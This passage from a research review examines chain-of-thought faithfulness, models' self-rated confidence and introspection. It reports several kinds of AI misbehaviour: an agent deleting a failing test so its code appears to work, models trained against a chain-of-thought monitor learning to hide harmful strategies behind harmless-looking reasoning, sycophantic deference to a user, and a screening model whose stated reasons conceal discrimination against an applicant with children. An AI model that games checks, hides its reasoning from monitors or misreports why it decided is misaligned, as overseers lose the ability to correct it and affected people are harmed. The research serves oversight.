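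Training improved this only when it targeted the statement itself. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning and another to report them correctly in the final line. They scored both by balanced accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. The first copy scored 74% in its reasoning but only 50% in its final line, while the second scored 86% in its final line. The researchers examined 50 of the second copy's remaining omissions, and in 32 of them the model presented the influenced answer as its own knowledge.

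A model's internal activations often contain information about where its answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes can detect whether an answer relied more on the prompt or on the model's training, even if the probes were trained without examples in which the two conflict. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such information when asked where an answer came from. They had four open-weight models answer a question with a document in the prompt, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

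Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed what the models reported. The researchers then replaced the results a model had cached while processing the question and answer with those cached in a run with a different document. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, yet the report always switched to match the other run. The models were therefore relying on a trace of the earlier computation rather than rereading the document. The reports were single words about simple facts, and the test included only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and report.

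Afendulev and colleagues could not tell whether the trace records which source the model used or only that the document supported the answer. In their test, a model given a document stating that Paris is the capital of France should name the document as its source. Zhou and colleagues would count that as a false attribution, because the model would have answered Paris anyway. When a model credits a document, it may therefore show only that the document agrees with the answer, not that the document determined it.

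## Whether self-rated confidence tracks the decision better than the argument does

Jeripity Venkata advises watching a model's confidence instead of its argument, based on the 1-to-5 ratings from the flip-pair experiment. These ratings contained some information about the decision, but the experiment did not test whether they contain more than a reader could get from the reasoning.

### Confidence, fame and knowledge

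Across all the questions, models were more confident about more famous subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.305 on a scale from −1 to 1. Jeripity Venkata calls this figure misleading because it comes from the gap between the two groups of subjects. Models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, there was almost no correlation between fame and confidence (−0.005).

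On obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident if they had answered the question correctly before seeing any document (r = 0.134). This accounts for about 2% of the variation in their confidence ratings. Jeripity Venkata describes the correlation as genuine but weak introspective access to what the model knows.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right, such as occupations, and which it usually gets wrong, such as film directors. Its ratings would then correlate with its knowledge even if it could not tell whether it remembered the particular fact. Researchers could check whether another model's earlier answers predict the ratings as well as the model's own answers do. If so, the ratings reflect how hard the question is for models in general.

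### Confidence and the decision

In C2, a user challenges the model's earlier answer about an obscure subject. Less confident models were more likely to follow the document, while fame had no detectable effect. The logistic regression coefficient for confidence was −0.475, so each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds of following the document by 0.62. A model that follows the document half the time at a confidence rating of 3 would follow it about 38% of the time at 4 and 28% at 5.

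The average ratings also differed between the three kinds of response:

| Response | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the document | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| Neither followed nor resisted | 3.70 | 4.42 |
| Resisted the document | 4.42 | 4.84 |

The order is the same for famous and obscure subjects, but no single cut-off would work for both. A rating of 4 is typical when a model follows a document about a famous subject, but well above average when it follows one about an obscure subject.

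The next table gives the correlation between confidence and the decision for each model, over all conditions and both groups of subjects. A negative number means that less confident responses were more likely to follow the document.

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | −0.230 | −0.27 to −0.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.227 | −0.29 to −0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.223 | −0.28 to −0.17 |
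| DeepSeek V3 | −0.218 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | −0.213 | −0.25 to −0.17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.156 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | −0.022 | −0.10 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | +0.012 | −0.07 to +0.10 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Claude's confidence ratings varied more than any other model's, but they were almost unrelated to its decisions.

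### What happened with Claude

Jeripity Venkata attributes the result to a reversal under C4, the condition that tells the model to rely on its own knowledge. On this account, Claude was less confident when it followed the document under C2 but often followed it with high confidence under C4, and the two patterns cancelled out. Jeripity Venkata calls this "performance of calibration without calibration".

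This is doubtful, because the paper reports a correlation of −0.587 for Claude on obscure subjects when C2 and C4 are combined. If a reversal under C4 had cancelled the pattern from C2 on these questions, the correlation should be near zero. The cause must therefore lie at least partly in the responses this figure excludes, which are those about famous subjects and those from C3, where the prompt restricts the model to the document.

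C3 alone could produce an overall correlation of zero, without any reversal under C4. Models nearly always followed the document under C3, so C3 supplied roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all the responses in which Claude followed it. The rating also means something different under C3, since a model can be confident that it has reported the document correctly without believing it. Suppose Claude always gives a 5 under C3, while elsewhere it averages 2 when it follows the document and 4 when it resists (these numbers are invented). If C3 supplies two-thirds of the cases of following, their average rating is ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 2 = 4, the same as the average for resisting, so the overall correlation is zero.

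GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. Its correlation was −0.726 for C2 and C4 on obscure subjects but only −0.227 overall, a drop almost as large as Claude's. Jeripity Venkata attributes GPT-4o's drop to C3 and the famous subjects, which may well explain Claude's too. Temperature is a less likely cause, because running GPT-4o at Claude's setting of 1 left its correlation for C2 and C4 nearly unchanged at −0.735.

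A reversal could still have happened on famous subjects under C4, but the published tables don't show whether it did because they don't give Claude's correlation for each condition and group separately.

### A rating that follows the reasoning

Since the model writes its reasoning first, it can base its rating on that text. If it has just written that it lacks specific knowledge of a subject, it will probably give a low rating, but a reader could have predicted that rating from the same statement. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the model may produce the rating along with the reasoning, and suggests randomising the order.

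Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, doesn't count a model's description of its internal state as evidence of introspection if the description could be inferred from the model's earlier output. The 1-to-5 ratings have not passed this test, because nobody has checked whether they contain any information that the preceding text doesn't.

Other experiments suggest that stated confidence can draw on more than the text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which rated answers it had already given. The information behind the rating appeared in the model's activations immediately after the answer, before the model read the request for a rating. Activations at that point explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while the probabilities of the answer's words explained 10%. When the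 researchers replaced these activations with ones from a low-confidence answer to another question, the rating fell. But in the flip-pair experiment, the model gives its rating before its final answer, so it may have had no finished answer to evaluate.

The order may also make the ratings worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared two directions in the activations of small models. One distinguished high from low stated confidence, and the other distinguished questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B rated its confidence without solving the problem, the cosine similarity between them reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were opposed. The larger models in the flip-pair experiment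 can't have been affected this badly, because their ratings still rose slightly with their knowledge.

One remedy is to collect the rating in a separate run. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in those answers, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier ratings predicted which questions each model would abstain on, even after the researchers controlled for the probability the model had assigned to its answer. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a certain level of confidence and measured its answer probabilities in that same run, the probabilities already reflected the instruction. A rating given just before a decision may likewise reflect the decision instead of what led to it.

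### Ratings near the top of the scale

About 91% of Gemini's ratings were 5, so its correlation of about −0.2 depends on the remaining 9%. Under C2, Gemini followed the document and gave a rating of 1 or 2 in only 1% of its responses, compared with 47% for Llama, so a monitor that flagged low ratings would almost never flag Gemini.

Other models have the same problem. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

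A different rating scale would make self-rated confidence somewhat more informative. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about correctness a model's ratings captured, where 1 means all of it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.92 from 0 to 100 and 0.95 from 0 to 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.79 on the same scales. The scale from 0 to 5 distinguished right from wrong answers least well in every model they tested, and the flip-pair experiment used an even coarser one. The weak correlations in that experiment may therefore understate what the models could report.

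Jeripity Venkata also recommends watching for hedged answers, but counts every response labelled NEITHER as a hedge. Some of these responses were new mistakes, such as when Gemini made up Venice as someone's birthplace, and a confident invention should not count as a sign of uncertainty.

Hedging within the reasoning is hard to check against what the model computes. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step of a chain as

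F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. A step that sounds 0.9 certain when the internal estimate is 0.6 scores 0.7. Training models to reason did not by itself improve these scores. The researchers estimated C in three ways, and the estimates often disagreed. For the same set of very hard questions, they put QwQ-32B's average internal confidence at 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82. Whether the model's wording is too cautious or about right therefore depends partly on which estimate one uses.

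### Whether models can report their own states

Confidence shows what Jeripity Venkata calls "genuine self-knowledge" only if the model has information that an outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could often identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but it did so from the sentence's style, which an outsider could also judge. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting.

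A similar dispute concerns prompts that contradict what a model has learned. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations represented the answer it had learned and the false answer in the prompt. They sorted each measurement into three levels and showed the model some labelled examples. Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B then predicted the level for new cases with 42% to 54% accuracy. The researchers took this as some evidence that the models could monitor their own beliefs.

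Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the task with simple classifiers that saw only the model's initial encodings of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers got 48% to 57%, so the models' success did not require access to their own states. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names reveal how common each subject is. The flip-pair experiment is less open to this explanation, because fame did not predict confidence among its obscure subjects, but it did not test other cues in the question.

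Experiments that alter a model's activations directly provide stronger evidence. Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues tested open-weight models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with something. Two models that could detect injections often reported one in this condition too, so they may have been detecting that something was unusual instead of inspecting their own states. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports and tested whether models could use their confidence strategically. Recent models could, but only coarsely and in some contexts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls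 the evidence on privileged access mixed.

### Predicting a decision is not explaining it

Confidence can help cause a decision. In the abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations to make it more or less confident. It abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest. No comparable test exists for the 1-to-5 ratings and the choice between a document and the model's own knowledge.

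The prompt may affect both the rating and the decision. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. Under C2, the user's challenge could therefore both lower the model's confidence and make it switch. The risk is greater for the correlations that combine C2 and C4, which use different prompts, than for the coefficient of −0.475, which comes from C2 alone.

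A rating also doesn't explain the choice. If a model rates its confidence at 2 and follows the document, a reader learns that it was unsure, but not why it trusted the document more than its memory. In the Seki pair, the rating doesn't even predict the decision, because Claude gave the same rating both times and only its sentences about the politician revealed what it decided.

A fair comparison would run the verdict-recovery test twice, once with readers who see only the rating and once with readers who see only the reasoning. Given how well the annotators in *PRIMEAPE* did with rationales, the second group might well recover more verdicts.

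### Training models to state their confidence

Jeripity Venkata warns that the signal may erode if developers train models to produce ratings that look well calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show how this can happen. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while a wrong answer given with 0.2 loses only 0.04.

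Training brought the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, but did not make it better at giving right answers higher ratings than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time can match its average confidence to its accuracy by always stating 70%, even though that rating would be the same for right and wrong answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

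This happened because the model rarely tried low ratings during training, so it had little chance to learn when they would be rewarded. Wang and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage that taught the model to use the whole scale and to give its own wrong answers low ratings. This improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers across five training methods. Training therefore need not make ratings less informative, but a monitor should check that they still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because average calibration can be good even when they don't.

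## What a reader can infer from a chain of thought

People who want to know why a model gave an answer usually read its chain of thought, because even a well-calibrated confidence rating doesn't include reasons. What they can learn from a chain of thought depends on the kind of statement and whether they can check it.

### How often researchers rely on the text

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning, dated from the end of April 2024 to early June 2025. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper, including the sentences around words related to explainability and transparency. It then judged which of the paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect a model's computation.

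In 18.6% of the papers, part of the method would fail, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its chains. In another 3.1%, an argument about safety or deployment would fail, for a total of 21.7%. A further 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not depend on them. Reliance was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), while law and finance were close to the average (3 of 13).

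The 21.7% is probably too high as a count of explicit claims. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other on a five-level scale in 80% of cases. But GPT-4o put ten of the 100 papers in the top two levels when the human annotator did not. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, matching its rate in the full set, the annotator disagreed with nearly half of those placements. Most of the ten papers used chains of thought in their methods, for instance as a training reward, without claiming that the chains explain anything. The counts for medicine, robots and law are more reliable because the researchers added manual checks for those fields, but they are small.

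An earlier version of the survey, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 papers out of 1,000. Its figure for autonomous systems was 63% (17 of 27), compared with 38% in the newer version, so the exact percentages depend heavily on how the papers are classified. The sample is also a year and a half old. Reliance on chains of thought did not decline over the months it covers, but we can't tell from the sample whether researchers have become more careful since.

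### Readers misjudge which steps mattered

To use a chain of thought as an explanation, a reader has to work out which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They took the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 grade-school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. Each person answered 50 of these questions and could earn a bonus for doing well.

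The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a technical degree or familiarity with reasoning models. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

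However, the test may be harder than the task most readers care about. Levy and colleagues measured what shapes the next sentence, and readers might be better at judging what shapes the final answer. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model started its next sentence differently without it. Another of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and would be a natural choice, but the distance was still in the prompt when that option was deleted. In another problem, deleting the correct option led the model to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead of dividing it by 4, which gives the same result.

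Even so, the result limits what a reader can infer from the text alone. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* could usually tell which verdict a rationale supported, but it is harder to tell which of its sentences the model used.

### Explaining one answer and noticing trouble

Barez and colleagues support the continued use of chains of thought for communication and monitoring. But they want researchers to test a chain's faithfulness before presenting it as an explanation, and to report the test alongside the claim.

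The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, thinks that critics have read too much into the experiments. One test the essay criticizes inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning. This is as if an experimenter asked you which language people mostly speak in Paris, took control of your voice to make you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you give the final answer yourself. The test would count you as unfaithful if you answered "French", because that contradicts what you had just said, and you would pass if you answered "Italian", even though you know that is false.

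This is a good objection to tests that insert text into a model's chain of thought, but not to tests that use planted cues, where the model writes the whole chain itself. On planted cues, nostalgebraist argues that people also leave out many of the factors that influence their decisions, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless. The essay recommends reading the chain in good faith while accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. It also argues that the content of a chain must matter because strings of dots don't help ordinary models. Gekhman and colleagues have since weakened that argument by finding that meaningless filler can help, although recalled facts helped more.

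Barez and colleagues attribute a related view to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative despite being unfaithful. On this view, a reasonable explanation of a correct answer can be useful even if the model reached the answer differently. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor who checks that justification and finds it sound has good grounds for the diagnosis, however the model reached it.

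Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations may lead doctors to trust the model too much and hide systematic errors. The next patient might resemble the same training cases but have a different disease, and the model could again copy their diagnosis and write an equally fluent justification. A doctor who checks the argument can learn whether this diagnosis is well supported, but not when the model is likely to fail.

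A chain of thought can help someone monitor a model for signs of trouble even if it doesn't fully explain the model's answer. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test so that its program appears to work, a monitor can check the files to see whether it did. It doesn't matter much whether that sentence caused the deletion or whether the chain left out other influences. But an agent that writes no such sentence may still have such a plan.

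A monitor can expect to see more in a chain of thought when the behaviour takes more working out, as the experiments with cues that needed decoding suggested. One commenter in a forum discussion of Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* expects the same of harmful plans, because a model would need its chain of thought to work out how to avoid getting caught.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, another forum post, suggests asking why a model would mention anything in its chain of thought, given that reinforcement learning rewards accuracy and probably brevity. Writing down an intermediate result helps the model get the answer right, but mentioning that a professor's opinion influenced its answer does not. We should therefore expect chains of thought to record calculations more reliably than influences.

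Training can also make a chain less useful to a monitor. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor's judgement of the chain was part of the training reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

### Reasons people give for choices they did not make

Psychologists have long debated how well people can explain their own behaviour. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind what they do. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how Nisbett and Wilson tested this. They compared participants' accounts of their own behaviour with the predictions of a control group given only a general description of the situation. If the participants were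 no more accurate than the control group, they probably had no special information about themselves. Critics replied that accuracy is a poor measure of introspection, and the debate stalled.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported in interviews afterwards. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that these interviews confirmed the effect, and that participants had not simply been afraid to say that something was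 odd.

Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones concerned swapped photographs, and found no differences between the two groups. Some participants cited features of the swapped-in face that their chosen face lacked, so these could not have been their reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

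In the 2006 study, another 80 people gave 228 usable explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues compared the texts using word frequencies and latent semantic analysis, an older method of turning texts into vectors. They found very few differences between the two sets of explanations.

This resembles the flip-pair result, in which similar text accompanied opposite decisions, and it has similar weaknesses. "Nice eyes" is a plausible reason for choosing almost any face, and a comparison of vectors may miss a small difference that matters. The result also does not show that people invent reasons for the choices they really made. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility but call it a radical reading of their results.

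The participants also gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. A closer parallel is Chua and Evans's test, in which a wrong answer was inserted as the model's own earlier reply. The models' responses rarely acknowledged its influence.

### Whether models should meet a higher standard

If people's explanations are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to demand more from a model. Barez and colleagues think that a higher standard is justified for three reasons:

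- In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and professional licences, while researchers often use chains of thought without any such check.
- People don't normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say, but developers can train a model to hide its objectives, deliberately or by accident.
- Inspecting a person's private thoughts would raise legal and moral objections, whereas researchers may inspect a model's activations.

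The first reason is a better argument for checking chains of thought than for requiring them to be faithful. We accept a doctor's diagnosis partly because a scan can confirm it, and the same scan could confirm a model's diagnosis. The second reason is the strongest, because it means that the signs we use to recognize an honest explanation from a person may not work for a model. The third is weaker in practice than in principle because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, the most detailed methods of inspection scale poorly.

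An experimenter can also check a model in a way that isn't possible with people, by giving it the same case again with one detail changed. The model will have no memory of the first attempt, whereas a person asked to reconsider a job application with a different name on it would remember the original.

### What each kind of statement supports

| Part of the text | What a reader may infer | How to check further |
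|---|---|---|
| A recited fact | The model can produce this claim, which may be false | Look it up |
| A stated reason for preferring one answer | The answer should change if this reason no longer applies | Change that factor and run the case again |
| A credited source | The source probably agrees with the answer | Remove the source and run the case again |
| An admission that something swayed the answer | The influence deserves investigation | Remove the influence and run the case again |
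| No mention of a factor | Very little | Change the factor and run the case again |

Checking the facts in a chain of thought can reveal that an answer rests on a mistake, but facts that fit both answers can't explain why the model chose one over the other. A model's admission that a suggestion influenced its answer doesn't prove that the suggestion had any effect. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini named many suggestions that had made no difference to its answer.

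When a chain of thought doesn't mention a factor, the omission is only weak evidence. A reader can't conclude from it that the factor played no part in the answer. As Zaman and Srivastava argue, it also doesn't prove that the chain is unfaithful.

### Running a case again with one factor changed

Suppose a letting agent uses a model to screen applications for a flat that costs £1,000 a month. One applicant earns £2,400 a month, has good references and mentions two young children. The model recommends rejection. Its reasoning describes the references favourably but gives the low income as the decisive factor, since the usual guideline is three times the rent. It doesn't mention the children.

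The agent can check the arithmetic and the guideline, and both may be correct. But if income was decisive, the model should accept an otherwise identical applicant who earns enough. To test this, the agent raises the income to £3,200 and changes nothing else. In a separate test, the agent restores the original income and removes the mention of the children. The agent runs each version 20 times because answers can vary between runs.

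| Version of the application | Rejections in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Income raised to £3,200 | 17 |
| Children not mentioned | 6 |

The difference between 18 and 17 could easily be due to chance. A gap as large as the one between 18 and 6 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The model still rejected the applicant when the income was higher, and it usually accepted the applicant when the income was lower but there were no children. Low income was therefore not necessary for a rejection and not usually enough to cause one, so the reasoning misled the agent about the decision even though every fact in it was true.

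The agent needs both tests to reach this conclusion. If either low income or children had been enough for the model to reject an applicant, raising the income alone would have changed nothing, even though income was one of the model's reasons. Changing both factors together would reveal such a case. Removing a detail can also change more than intended. Without the children, for example, the flat may look large enough for the household. For comparison, the agent can remove something irrelevant, such as the applicant's taste in music, and see how often the answer changes.

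This method needs no access to the thinking tokens or the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models that return only a summary of their thinking. It does require many runs and a guess about which factors to vary. It measures how the model tends to treat this application, so it can't establish what caused the answer in any single run.

### Training models to give explanations that match their behaviour

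Developers could use the same comparison as a training signal. Pres and colleagues propose training models on groups of related responses instead of judging each response separately. For a chain of thought, they would change the factor that the chain calls decisive and compare the two answers. A consistency score φ is 0 if the chain explains the difference between the two cases and −1 if it doesn't. Training would then maximise

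ordinary training objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The letting model would score −1, because its answer barely depended on the income that it called decisive.

Training could remove this mismatch by getting the model either to disclose the children's influence on its decision or to decide on the basis of income. Only the second change would help the applicant. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they keep the ordinary objective in the formula. They add that enforcing consistency may reduce performance on tasks that benefit from flexibility.

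Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, put a version of this idea into practice. Their method works on pairs of prompts, such as one with a planted cue and one without:

1. The model answers both prompts.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the cued prompt and predicts the answer to the other one.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
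4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

In one of their examples, a woman ate the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the matter minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see this in its reasoning.

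A model could game such a test by always claiming that the cue swayed it. Hase and Potts therefore scored the simulator with

score = √(share of swayed answers detected × share of unswayed answers correctly cleared)

A model that always reports being swayed by a cue would score 0, because the simulator would never classify an unswayed answer correctly. Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On one of them, which tests logical implication, the simulator detected 12% of swayed answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to kinds of cue that were not used in training. Describing the test in the prompt also raised Qwen3-235B's score, but training produced a score 25 points higher than the best prompt did. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by only one or two points.

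The method improved scores much less for cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. Hase and Potts connect this with earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

Gains were also small when the second prompt was a related question instead of the same question without a cue, such as one asking for the least instead of the most, or about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on the logical-implication questions and not at all on MMLU. On two other sets of questions, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two kinds of prompt pair and found that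 neither kind of training transferred to the other, so training a model to report when a user's opinion influenced its answer does not teach it to explain its other answers.
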